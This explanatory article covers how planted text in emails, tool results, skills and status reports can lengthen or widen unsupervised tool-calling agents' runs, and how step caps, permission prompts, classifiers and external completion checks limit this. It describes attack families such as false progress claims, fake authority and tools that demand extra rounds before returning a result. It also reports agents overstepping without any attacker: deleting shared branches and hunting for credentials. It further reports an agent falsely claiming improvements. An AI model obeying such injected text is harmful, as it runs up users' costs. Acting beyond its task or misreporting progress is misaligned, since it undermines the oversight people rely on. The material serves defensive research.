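# How prompt injection makes an unsupervised tool-calling agent exceed its intended steps, and how monitoring can detect it

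## How a tool-calling agent chooses its next step and decides to stop

A tool-calling agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model can request tools, which are outside functions such as searching the web, reading a file or sending an email. The program runs the requested tools and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next action. Companies use these agents to write software, sort email and process documents, sometimes for hours without supervision.

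An outsider can plant instructions in text that the agent reads, and the model may follow them. Security researchers call this well-known weakness indirect prompt injection, because the agent fetches the planted text during its work instead of receiving it directly from the attacker. Most discussion of the problem concerns stolen data, but planted text can also make an agent work far longer than its task needs or use tools the task doesn't require. Both effects depend on how the agent's loop works.

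### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent has to enter the totals from three suppliers' emailed invoices in a spreadsheet. It has one tool that lists the messages in the inbox, one that opens a message and one that writes to the spreadsheet. A script starts the agent at night, and nobody watches it run. The job needs five tool calls: one to list the messages, three to open the invoices and one to write the totals.

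The program first assembles the context, which is everything the model reads before it chooses an action. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents a kit for building agents on the company's Claude models, the context starts with the user's request, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions and any earlier conversation. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, here the name of a mail folder. The program, not the model, runs the call and appends the output to the context as a tool result. The model then reads the whole context again, including the new call and its result, and chooses its next action. Anthropic calls each such round trip a turn.

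After the first call, the context contains three subject lines. The model chooses to open those messages next based on the task and the list, not because the step is hard-coded. After it reads them, the context contains the invoice totals, which the model copies into the arguments of the write call. An agent cannot simply ignore what its tools return, because every step after the first depends on it.

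An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of calls and results in one run, and this small job has more than one correct trajectory. The model can open the messages one at a time, which takes six replies, five with a call and a last one with only text. It can also request all three reads in a single reply, since Anthropic's kit can run read-only tools side by side, which reduces the total to four replies. Anthropic's example, a request to fix the failing tests in one file, also fits five calls into four turns. The agent runs the tests in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits one and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth.

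Tool errors return to the model the same way results do, and agents usually respond by calling another tool. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke tools to see how agents respond. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tool servers.) They ran 25 tasks on three agent programs, all of which returned errors to the model as text and let it decide whether to retry, switch tools or give up. After 1,302 failed calls, the agents next called a different tool 57% of the time, called the same tool 21% of the time, and gave a final answer 22% of the time. The experiment involved no attacker, so these further calls were ordinary responses to errors.

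### Why a tool result can act as an instruction

A language model reads instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), which includes the developer's rules, the user's request and the supplier's email. Conventional software keeps instructions separate from data, so a spreadsheet program does not carry out a sentence that someone types into a cell. Labels mark where each part of the model's input comes from, and developers train models to give the parts different weight. But the labels are also text in the same sequence, and nothing in the program enforces the model's learned tendency to respect them.

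*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the problem starts when agents paste tool results into the next prompt, as many do. A string that a tool returns can then disclose data and also become "instruction-bearing prompt material" that steers later calls. Suppose the second supplier's email has, below the total, a paragraph addressed to whatever software processes the invoice. The program treats this paragraph like any other part of a tool result, but the model reads it as one instruction among many, most of which it should follow. If the model complies, the resulting tool call has the same form as one made for the user, so the program cannot tell from the request alone whether the user or the email prompted it.

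Computer security has long called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program into using its own authority for them. Tan and colleagues describe a coding assistant that reads a planted request in a bug report, uses a legitimate tool to open a file containing an access token, and returns the token "for debugging". To test how readily text passes through tools, they also placed marked strings in files, environment variables (settings that a program inherits from the computer it runs on) and call arguments, then looked for those strings in the fields that a model would read. The strings appeared in 12 of the 33 MCP server projects that this test covered. This shows only that such text can reach a model. Whether the model then obeys it varies a great deal with the model and the attack.

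Planted text can enter the context at several places:

- **Fetched content.** Web pages, emails, bug reports and README files (the introductory notes that come with a software project) reach the agent because its task sends it to read them.
- **Tool responses.** A lookup service returns fields that strangers may have filled in, such as a product review or the description of a software package.
- **Error messages.** The server that returns results also writes the errors, and an error that names some further step as the remedy looks like routine troubleshooting.
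- **Tool descriptions.** The text that explains what a tool does is in the context before the first call, whether or not the agent ever uses that tool. With MCP, the tool server supplies it.
- **Skills.** A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. The agent loads it in order to follow it, so a planted line needs no disguise as data.

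Anyone who knows the address can send an email to the invoice inbox, but the text in a skill or tool server can do harm only after someone installs the skill or connects the server.

### How a run ends

The loop itself contains no notion of a finished job. Something has to end it, and developers use three arrangements.

In the first, the model's output explicitly indicates whether it is done. One of the three agents that Iannillo and colleagues ran comes from a benchmark called MCP-Bench, and it plans in rounds. In every round, the model must return its reasoning, a list of tools to call and a yes-or-no field for whether to continue. The run stops when the model sets that field to no.

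The second arrangement has no such field. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the documentation for its Agents SDK (software development kit), defines a reply as final when it is text of the expected type and contains no tool calls. Anthropic's kit and the standard agent from LangChain, a widely used library, work the same way. The invoice agent finishes when it writes that it has entered the totals and makes no further tool calls, so no decision to stop is recorded.

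Iannillo and colleagues found a large difference between the two designs on the same tasks with the same models. With faulty tools, the agent with the explicit field averaged 8.3 calls per run, against 2.5 for the LangChain agent and 1.9 for the OpenAI agent. After a failed call, the explicit-field agent gave up and answered 11% of the time, compared with 49% for the OpenAI agent. The researchers suggest that when a closing answer is enough to end the run, writing one is the easiest option for a model with nothing left to try. The designs also differ in other ways, such as how they plan, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole gap.

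The agent's decision to continue or stop depends on how the model interprets its context, and that interpretation is unreliable even without tampering. In one run, all three of the agent's tools refused access. The model wrote in its reasoning that it "could stop", but it kept retrying until the run failed. In 38 of the 450 runs under realistic faults, the agent called the same broken tool at least three times in a row, and the longest such chain had 12 retries. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the model never distinguished permanent errors from temporary ones.

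In the third arrangement, a program outside the model determines when the agent stops. It applies a test, such as a suite of software tests or a target score, and sends the agent back to work until the result passes. This suits jobs with a measurable outcome. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, has research agents that work overnight to improve evaluation metrics and hand in finished code changes by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). For the invoices, the test might check that the spreadsheet has three new rows and that each total matches the attached document. Text in the agent's context cannot directly change the test's criteria, but it can still mislead the agent about how to meet them. If the test can never pass, the agent keeps running.

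All three arrangements usually also have a step cap, a fixed limit that the program enforces on turns, calls, tokens, time or money. The defaults and their units vary widely. Anthropic's kit has no limit on turns or spending unless the developer sets one. OpenAI's kit defaults to 10 turns, according to Tessl's *core agents*, a copy of the documentation. LangGraph, the engine under LangChain's agents, defaults to 25 "super-steps", according to LangChain's *Graph API overview*. A super-step is one tick of the scheduler. A model reply takes one, and the round of tool calls that follows takes another.

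| Framework | What the cap counts | Default cap | Used by the invoice run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent kit | turns with a tool call | none | 3 to 5 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | turns | 10 | 4 to 6 |
| LangGraph | scheduler steps | 25 | about 8 to 12 |

The lower figure in the last column is for a run that opens all three emails at once, and the higher figure is for a run that opens them one at a time.

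Iannillo and colleagues raised the limit in OpenAI's kit to 40 turns, gave the MCP-Bench agent 40 rounds, and left LangGraph's limit at 25 steps, which allows about 12 cycles of reply and tool use. Agents seldom reached these limits. With OpenAI's kit, 14 of 450 runs reached 40 turns, and in the other two set-ups a time limit of 3,000 seconds took effect first.

A cap on one unit, such as steps, may do little to limit another, such as tool calls. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer named nirgi reported a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without triggering a limit of 50. Another user explained that LangGraph counts all the tool calls in one model reply as one step. Developers also raise caps when legitimate tasks reach them. LangChain's troubleshooting page *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* recommends a higher limit for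 complex agents, and its sample code sets 1,000. A cap high enough for the longest legitimate task also allows a task that needs only five calls to make many more.

### Who approves the calls

A person can naturally step in after the model requests an action and before the program executes it. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for permission by default before each command or file change.

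A person at that point can compare the request with what they intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from an internal incident log that this comparison could have caught. One agent, asked to clean up old branches of a code repository, went to delete branches on the shared server. Another met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A third, told to cancel "my job", tried to delete whichever job had the most similar name. Anthropic attributes these cases to an overeager model, with no attacker involved. But an injected instruction would produce the same kind of request, close to the task but outside what the user authorised, and the same comparison would catch it.

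People who watch an agent also notice when it goes on too long. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code and attributed 17% to Claude being slow, hanging or excessive. This category includes slowness as well as unnecessary work, so 17% is only an upper bound on the share of interruptions made because the agent was doing too much.

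Approval only works if someone reads the request. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to one Anthropic figure and 97% according to another. These rates are weak evidence that users don't read the prompts, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. So Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replace one ordinary prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

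Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with the classifier, and the testers may have been careless because the code was not their own. Their decline over a session is harder to attribute to the setting. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An attack that makes an agent take extra steps also produces extra prompts, so it would tire the person who might notice it.

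Many users had already stopped approving calls one by one. In the February 2026 measurements, new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to watching and intervening when needed. That seems reasonable, but it assumes someone is watching. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when needed.

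A turn in Claude Code is a stretch of unattended work, measured from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The evidence is less certain for agents outside Claude Code. Anthropic had Claude grade 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, and a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, or 67% for highly complex tasks. These figures are a model's guesses from partial records, and Anthropic cannot see any review that customers do afterwards. Agents that monitor email and alert staff to urgent business messages were among the groups with the highest autonomy scores. They scored 7.5 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. The invoice agent would be similar, since it looks harmless, runs alone and reads text from strangers.

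Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which the classifier, instead of the user, reviews actions, as a preview in March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the individual and team plans, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Some users had gone further on their own, starting a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks. When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. In an unattended run, the program ends the process instead.

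OpenAI has built something similar for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, an area with restricted access to files and the network, and most of its actions there need no approval. When Codex asks to go beyond the sandbox, a second agent can judge the request in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* reports that around 99% of such requests are approved. The second agent does not review routine actions that the sandbox already permits, so it would never see a run that only repeats those actions.

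Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code, from one that runs only file reads without asking to one that runs nearly everything without asking. For unsupervised work, it suggests that the developer either list the exact tools the agent may use and have the program refuse the rest, or turn off the checks and run the whole agent in a container, a sealed-off environment on the computer. The list is the obvious choice for the invoices, since the developer can approve the three tools in advance. But the list doesn't restrict how the agent uses those tools, so the agent could still read the same email forty times or write to the wrong spreadsheet.

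### Length and breadth

An agent's intended steps are the calls, tools and permissions that the user's task needs, allowing for the ordinary variation between runs that nobody has attacked. They have a length (the number of steps the agent takes) and a breadth (the tools it uses, the arguments it passes to them and the permissions it draws on).

Lengthening means making the agent take more steps than the task needs. For example, a sentence in one email could get the invoice agent to reopen all three messages repeatedly to verify the totals. The agent may still use only its three tools and enter every total correctly, in which case the user finds three correct rows in the morning but is charged more for the run.

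Widening means making the agent use tools, arguments or permissions that the task does not need. A planted sentence that gets the agent to open a message from the payroll department widens the run, even though the agent legitimately has the tool for opening messages. Forwarding the invoices to an outside address would be a clearer case, but it would require an email-sending tool that the agent should not have been given. A widened run can still be of normal length. An agent that reads the payroll message instead of the third invoice still makes five calls. Widening can also lengthen a run, since a detour through a new tool usually takes extra steps.

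Ordinary variation in the number of steps makes it hard to define when an agent has taken too many. Iannillo and colleagues saw the same tasks take over four times as many calls on one agent program as on another, and saw a dozen straight retries caused only by a broken tool. No universal number of steps marks a run as suspicious. Each run has to be compared with runs of the same agent on the same sort of task, and even then a run will look odd on a night when the mail server is down. In the invoice job, the range of things the agent opens is steadier than the number of calls it makes, because entering three totals gives it no reason to open the payroll folder, even when a tool is failing.

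## Injected text that keeps an agent from judging its task finished

The simplest way to lengthen a run is to tell the agent to repeat an action. In the 2023 post *LLM Apps*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi23, described using planted text to make ChatGPT call a plugin (an early kind of outside tool) repeatedly. The loop stopped after about ten calls, apparently because ChatGPT allowed no more in one turn. Rehberger didn't consider this a real threat to ChatGPT users, who paid a flat subscription and could stop the reply with a button. He was more concerned about automated back-end services that read untrusted data and call tools, because their costs could rise quickly.

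In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea on 144 tasks, using a second language model to simulate the tools. They ended each user request with an order to repeat an action. This raised the failure rate from 15.3% to 59.4% for an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% for Claude 2. These figures count tasks that the agent itself judged unsolved, so they don't show how many extra steps it took.

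An outside attacker usually can't write in the user's request, and the order mostly failed when it was in content the agent fetched. Zhang and colleagues built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for CSV files. When the order was in the user's request, it succeeded in 90% of cases with the Gmail agent and 85% with the CSV agent. When it was in an email or a data file, those rates fell to 20% and 0%. The researchers suspect that the CSV agent focused on the numbers and overlooked the text. The order was also unrelated to the task, which may have made it easier to ignore.

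The order to repeat was nevertheless hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues asked the model whether an instruction could be harmful or break the rules, and it flagged every attempt to steal data but none of the orders to repeat. When they asked about deliberate malfunction instead, it flagged at most 20% of those orders.

### Changing what counts as finished

An injected order to repeat an action competes with the user's task. A subtler attack supports the task but adds text saying that the agent hasn't finished it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) named this attack termination poisoning in *LoopTrap*. It works because the agent judges its progress from its context, part of which the attacker has written.

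Suppose the invoice agent has entered its three totals, but one of the emails describes the invoices as part of a longer reconciliation with several stages left. The email conflicts with the user's request and the record of calls, which indicate that the job is done. The model has no separate, protected definition of "finished" to check against, so if it gives the email enough weight, it requests another call, perhaps to reopen an invoice and compare the total.

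On the next turn, the context still contains the email, along with a record that shows the agent partway through its checks. This can make another check look like the natural next step, even if the attacker sends nothing more.

Planted text can prolong a run this way whenever the model's own output decides when to stop. An outside test removes that direct route.

Agents can misjudge whether a task is finished even when nobody interferes. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents handle simulated telecom-support cases and end each message to the customer with a tag for the task's current stage. They compared these tags with the actual state of the system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were mostly right after completion but wrong around nine times in ten mid-task. Three newer models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5) were right 74% to 100% of the time mid-task,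 but only 48% to 64% of the time after completion.

When the three newer models gave a wrong tag at completion, it always named an earlier stage, so they erred towards treating finished work as unfinished. Some of this may be due to wording, since the errors varied with whether the agent had to hand the case to a human, which finished its own work but left the customer's problem unsolved. The tags also didn't control the loop, so a wrong tag didn't by itself cause an extra call. Still, an attacker who wants a newer model to doubt that it has finished would be encouraging an error it already tends to make.

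### How much longer the runs became

Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can place text in at least one source the agent will read, such as a web page, a shared document or a skill, and who knows roughly what kind of task the agent does. The attacker can't see the agent's system prompt, change its code or adjust the text during the run. The attacker wants only to waste steps, not to steal data or alter the answer.

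They wrote ten kinds of text in four families:

- **False progress (three kinds).** The text gives the agent a low estimate of how much it has covered, sets out a series of further phases, or reports that it is nearly done but not quite.
- **Cognitive bias (three kinds).** The text imitates a directive from someone in authority, appeals to the effort already spent, or claims that experts check far more.
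- **Altered task structure (two kinds).** The text asks for checks that themselves need checking, or sets up prerequisites that depend on one another in a circle.
- **Reward (two kinds).** The text praises the agent for continuing, or gives its work an invented score that is too low.

The researchers tested these kinds of injected text on eight models, using 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and combine several facts. They adapted each kind of text to each task and ran every combination five times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. They measured the step amplification factor, which is the number of steps an agent takes under attack divided by the number it takes on the same task without attack.

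The average factor was 2.33. Praise for continuing had the largest effect, at 2.71, and circular prerequisites the smallest, at 1.99. The factor varied more between models than between kinds of text.

Xu and colleagues also built an automated attacker, LoopTrap, which tests how a model responds to different kinds of pressure, writes text for that model and task, and revises it after a failure. LoopTrap raised the average factor to 3.57, and on 86.3% of the tasks it found a text that at least doubled the number of steps. The best fixed kind of text for each model averaged 2.61 and succeeded on 71.7% of tasks, which is a fairer comparison than the 2.33.

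| Model | Average factor, fixed texts | Average factor, adapted texts | Tasks on which an adapted text at least doubled the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50 | 3.87 | 98.3% |
| Grok-4 | 3.36 | 4.07 | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 3.73 | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 4.22 | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 2.49 | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74 | 4.31 | 88.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73 | 3.34 | 86.7% |
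| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 2.61 | 71.8% |
| All eight | 2.33 | 3.57 | 86.3% |

These figures come from the paper's tables, where fixed texts affect GPT-4o-mini the most and GLM-5 the least. The paper's prose instead lists GPT-4o as the most affected and Gemini 3 Pro as the least.

A model's resistance to fixed texts was a poor predictor of its resistance to adapted ones. Gemini 3 Pro was among the least affected models with fixed texts and the most affected with adapted ones. A developer who sees little effect from a few stock injections therefore can't conclude that the model will resist other injections.

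In one example, the researchers asked an agent running GPT-4o which two capitals in ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, are furthest apart. The agent took six steps without an attack and seven with a general injected text about covering the topic thoroughly. The adapted text named the capitals and the distances between them and laid out the work in phases, so it read like part of the assignment. The agent followed the phases, searched six websites for a table of distances, found none, and calculated the distances from coordinates instead. It finished after 24 steps with the same answer as in the seven-step run.

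The 86.3% also depends on practice. LoopTrap had 20 rounds per task, with up to three attempts in each, and used the agent's record of reasoning and actions to revise failed texts. A real attacker can't see that record, and would have to practise on a copy of the agent or a similar one. But LoopTrap needed no more than five rounds to succeed on 79% of tasks.

The paper describes the threat as unbounded computation and reports a peak factor of 25, but the average factors of 2.33 and 3.57 are far lower. They would turn the invoice job's five calls into about 12 and 18 calls, respectively, and a default cap like OpenAI's would probably cut such a run short. Token use rises somewhat more than the number of steps, with an average increase of 3.93 times for the adapted texts.

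How long a run can continue depends largely on the code around the model. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, describe loops in agent software that keep triggering costly actions with no effective limit. In one of their examples, a loop around a web-search tool continues as long as the model keeps calling the tool. Such a flaw can run up costs without an attacker, but it also removes the limit that would otherwise contain a run affected by injected text.

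The experiment has other limits. Xu and colleagues simulated the tool results because real websites go offline, change and require logins, which would have made the attack's effect harder to isolate. A real page might have answered the agent's question and let it stop, or returned an error and caused more calls. The researchers also didn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell from the study how often a lengthened run still ends with the right answer, as the ASEAN run apparently did.

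The eight models are no longer current. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) reran LoopTrap on two newer models, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Sonnet 5, as a comparison for their own attack. LoopTrap multiplied the number of tool calls by between 2 and 10. This shows that it still works on some newer models, but they tested only two tasks, which is too few to rank the newer models against the older ones.

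### Why some tasks and models resist

The effect of the same injected text varied widely by subject. False authority multiplied steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics. Praise multiplied them by 3.71 on history and 1.68 on science. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how easily the agent can check that it has finished. If a sum comes out the same on a second calculation, the agent has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on the injected text. On a history question, the agent can always justify consulting one more source, so a claim that the research is incomplete is hard to refute and may be true.

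This explanation fits the mathematics result well but doesn't account for all the results. General-knowledge questions were among the more resistant, while technology questions were less resistant even though they often have definite answers. Each subject had only eight to ten tasks, so a few unusual ones could shift its average.

The same distinction matters in how a user words a task. "Enter the three totals" has a clear end, but an agent told to "check our suppliers' invoices for anything unusual" has to decide for itself how much checking is enough. Planted text can influence that decision without contradicting the user's request.

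Models also differed in which kinds of pressure affected them. Text that imitated someone in authority multiplied Kimi K2 Thinking's steps by 2.80, while demands for checks upon checks slightly shortened its runs, to 0.94 times their normal length. The same demands multiplied Grok-4's steps by 3.86. False authority had a fairly small effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, multiplying its steps by 1.63, but reminders of effort already spent multiplied them by 2.74.

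Xu and colleagues attribute these differences to four tendencies: deferring to authority, adopting a phased plan, verifying at length and falling into recursive checks. They suggest that models strongly inclined to follow instructions are more susceptible to claims of authority, while models that write long, thorough answers are more susceptible to suggestions that the work needs a little more refinement. If so, the habits that make an assistant careful also make it easier to keep from finishing. But they compared finished models and did not change any model's training, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

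LoopTrap estimates these tendencies from four trivial questions, each asked with and without planted text. When asked to name the largest ocean, GPT-4o normally needed two steps, but a planted demand for nested checks raised that to eight. To see whether the tendencies help to predict anything, the researchers also ran LoopTrap without this preliminary test. Its average factor fell from 3.57 to 2.95, and its success rate fell by about five percentage points. For GLM-5, though, the success rate was higher without the test, at 77.0% against 71.8%. The tendencies seem real, but they are a rough guide to any one model.

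### A true report can be enough

All ten kinds of text in LoopTrap mislead the agent about its progress. Yu and colleagues showed that an accurate report can keep an agent working just as long, if the agent has to wait for a condition that is never met.

Their attacker was the user, a customer who pays a flat fee for an agent service and wants to run up the provider's costs. This customer could write the request and supply one of the agent's tools, giving them far more control than someone who plants text in an email. The experiment is still useful because it separates the effect of the report from the effect of the instructions.

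Yu and colleagues had an agent running Qwen3.8-27B create a channel in a workplace chat system and post a message. An added sentence asked the agent to confirm, before stopping, that the system had finished synchronising its staff directory. A status tool truthfully reported whether it had. The researchers varied what was happening in the directory and kept the model, the task and the 40-turn limit the same.

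| Condition | Median tool calls | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| No request to confirm | 4 | agent stopped |
| Confirmation requested, status complete | 5 | agent stopped |
| Confirmation requested, ten updates and then none | 37 | agent stopped |
| Confirmation requested, updates never stop | 40 | limit reached |
| Updates never stop, but the tool checks only the version it saw first | 22 | agent stopped |

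The agent checked once and finished when the status was complete, but made 36 status checks and reached the limit when the status stayed pending. In another test, with a limit of 200, it made 200 calls in all three runs. The original task succeeded in every case because the agent had already created the channel and posted the message, and was only waiting.

The row with four calls shows that a busy directory doesn't affect the agent unless something makes the directory's status a condition for finishing. An outside attacker who controls only a status report therefore needs a task that already depends on that report. Otherwise, the attacker would also have to plant the condition, and the agent would have to accept it. For example, if the invoice agent's owner had told it to wait until each supplier's website showed the invoice as final, a supplier could keep it from finishing by leaving one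 invoice marked as provisional.

The last row suggests a remedy. There the agent had to wait only for the version of the directory that existed when it first looked, not for later changes. It still made 22 calls, but it could finish. A condition tied to a fixed moment, such as processing every invoice that was in the inbox at midnight, can be met even while the system keeps changing.

Models varied in how long they persisted. In tests on the same benchmark with a limit of 200 calls, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 5 calls to 26 and stopped by itself. Across five benchmarks of office work, amplification averaged about 19 for Qwen3.8-27B and about 4 for Sonnet 5. Yu and colleagues chose the tasks and searched for combinations that worked, so these averages describe successful attacks, not typical requests. They also simulated the pending updates.

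### Mistaking activity for progress

If injected text only makes an agent keep checking its finished work, the work stays unchanged. On open-ended tasks, extra steps can also make the result worse, and the agent may not notice. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied this without an attacker. They asked an agent to improve a sign-up website over six rounds and used simulated visitors to estimate how many people would sign up after each round, a number the agent could not see.

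The agent claimed an improvement in each of 54 rounds, but sign-ups had stayed the same or fallen in 56% of them. In one run, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing needless steps and making the page clearer. The agent then added customer testimonials and similar material and described each addition as a gain, though the additions lowered sign-ups to 91.

The pilot had only three runs for each way of judging the changes, with one model and one made-up website, and the exact percentages depend on how the researchers programmed the visitors. But the agent made the same claim whether or not it had helped, so its claims carried no information. In the real deployment that prompted the study, an agent worked on a consumer website for six weeks and judged its own progress. It accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.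 It kept going even after recognising the stagnation, because the rules counted a new analysis as progress.

An attacker may therefore need to do little to prolong an open-ended task. An agent that treats each further change as an improvement has no internal signal to stop, and an injected suggestion to refine the work matches its own assessment. Park and Choi did not test injected suggestions on such an agent.

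### Checking completion from outside

Xu and colleagues propose having a separate module, shielded from the injected text, judge whether the task is finished by comparing the agent's progress with objective criteria. They also propose that the agent give less weight to claims about progress that come from retrieved content. They tested neither idea. Other researchers have tested outside checks, but mainly to keep agents from stopping too early.

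Agents declare tasks finished too early often enough to explain the emphasis on preventing it. In one of Wang and colleagues' telecom cases, the agent declared the job done after measuring a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. *Push Your Agent* (2026) describes a controller for jobs with a target count, such as a backlog of items to process. When the agent tries to finish, the controller counts the items that have passed an external test and continues the run if the count is below the target.

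Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built a stricter version. Before the run, the developer lists the answers the task requires and the calculations the agent may use. A program records every tool result. To finish, the agent has to submit a certificate that links each answer to particular recorded results. A program that uses no language model then checks that those results exist, come from successful calls and concern the right subject and dates, and it recalculates the answer. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

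Liu started agents from unfinished tasks and counted how often they stopped without support for their answers. They did so in none of 66 runs with the certificate and in 40 of 66 with an existing controller. When agents started from finished tasks, neither the certificate nor the controller made them continue needlessly in any of 66 runs. A language model that read the full record allowed 18 unsupported stops and forced 21 needless continuations. The certificate added about one decision and a quarter of a US cent to each run.

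Those accuracy results are encouraging, but they don't show that the check would stop a poisoned agent. Both designs act when the agent tries to finish, which a poisoned agent doesn't do. To keep injected text from prolonging the run, the program would have to run the check itself, for example after every write to the spreadsheet, and end the run as soon as the check passed. If the check tested for three matching rows, a planted email could still distract the invoice agent before it wrote the last row, but not afterwards.

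A check that only sends the agent back to work can also lengthen runs. Liu's program makes the agent continue whenever something doesn't match, including when the program itself hits an error. If a planted email leads the agent to enter a wrong total, the check will correctly reject the total, and may keep rejecting it for as long as the agent relies on the email. Liu's tests limited these repeats by allowing the agent only four decisions and three additional tool calls. In other settings, the developer needs a step cap in addition to the check.

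The check also relies on the list of requirements and the record of results being correct, which Liu assumes. The certificate shows only that the answers follow from what the tools returned, so an invoice in which the supplier states a false total will pass. But the main protection against termination poisoning is that the agent doesn't write the requirements during the run, so text in an email can't add new ones.

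Many jobs have no such list. A second language model could then judge whether the work is complete, but it often has the same difficulty as the agent. Park and Choi gave a stronger model the agent's files and changes, and warned it that plausible decorations can reduce sign-ups. Even so, 44% of the changes it accepted had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, with five requirements that anyone could verify from the files, the same judge accepted no useless changes. When a program read the simulated sign-ups and accepted only changes that increased them, the website averaged 113 sign-ups at the end, compared with 87 when the model judged the changes and 77 when the agent judged itself.

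That approach requires a metric for success, and the metric can be a poor one. In one round, the agent removed the email verification step. Sign-ups rose, so the program recorded a gain, but the judge objected, with some justification, that the new accounts were unverified.

Language models that judge an agent's run from its record are also influenced by how the record looks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether these judges could spot runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated personal apps, the best judge scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. A judge that does this can't distinguish necessary steps from padding, and if it reads the full record, it also reads the injected text.

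Outside checks are therefore easiest to build for tasks like the invoices, which were already harder to prolong with planted text. Open-ended research and improvement work is more vulnerable, and often the only dependable limit is one the developer sets in advance, such as a number of sources to consult or a budget for the run.

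## Tools that demand extra calls before they return an answer

A hostile tool can lengthen a run by withholding a result that the agent needs until the agent has made extra calls. Termination poisoning makes an agent doubt work it has already finished, but here the agent is right to think that its task is unfinished.

Suppose the owner of the invoice agent adds an outside company's tool that reads totals from scanned invoices. An honest version takes a scan and returns a total. A hostile version puts the agent through several rounds first, using three kinds of reply:

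- **Progress.** The tool reports that one stage is complete and asks for another call to start the next.
- **Retry.** If the agent skips a stage or leaves out material that the tool asked for, the tool returns an error and asks for the same stage again.
- **Release.** After the last stage, the tool returns the correct total, just as the honest version would have.

Legitimate services also send replies that require another call. A search tool returns results one page at a time, a slow job reports that it is still running, and a web service rejects a form with an empty field. So no single reply from the malicious tool looks unusual, and the three totals the owner finds in the morning are correct.

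The outside checks that can limit termination poisoning don't help much here. Until the tool returns the missing total, the spreadsheet lacks a row, so a program that checks for three matching rows correctly lets the agent continue.

An attacker can publish such a tool, or a skill with the extra rounds written into its instructions, and wait for people to install it. The attacker can also take over a service that agents already use. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has taken over a service and can change only what it returns. The tool's name, address and description stay the same, so approving it at installation doesn't protect against what it returns later. The paper doesn't estimate how often attackers gain this control or explain why they would want it. The attack runs up the victim's bill but doesn't in itself pay the attacker.

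MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a wider category called *Agentic Resource Consumption*, which covers attacks that push an agent into expensive tool calls to waste resources and use up its budget. Examples include needless queries, single requests that trigger many others, and loops in which an agent keeps delegating tasks to itself.

### Longer calls and more calls

In a simulation that researchers described in January 2026, an attack of this kind made an agent write 658 times as much text. The researchers took tools from two benchmarks and changed only the text that a model reads, such as argument descriptions and error messages. An automated search chose the edits, and agents running on six models then answered the benchmarks' queries. The agents wrote between 87 and 1,298 tokens per query with the original tools, depending on the model and benchmark, and between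 57,255 and 90,298 with the altered ones.

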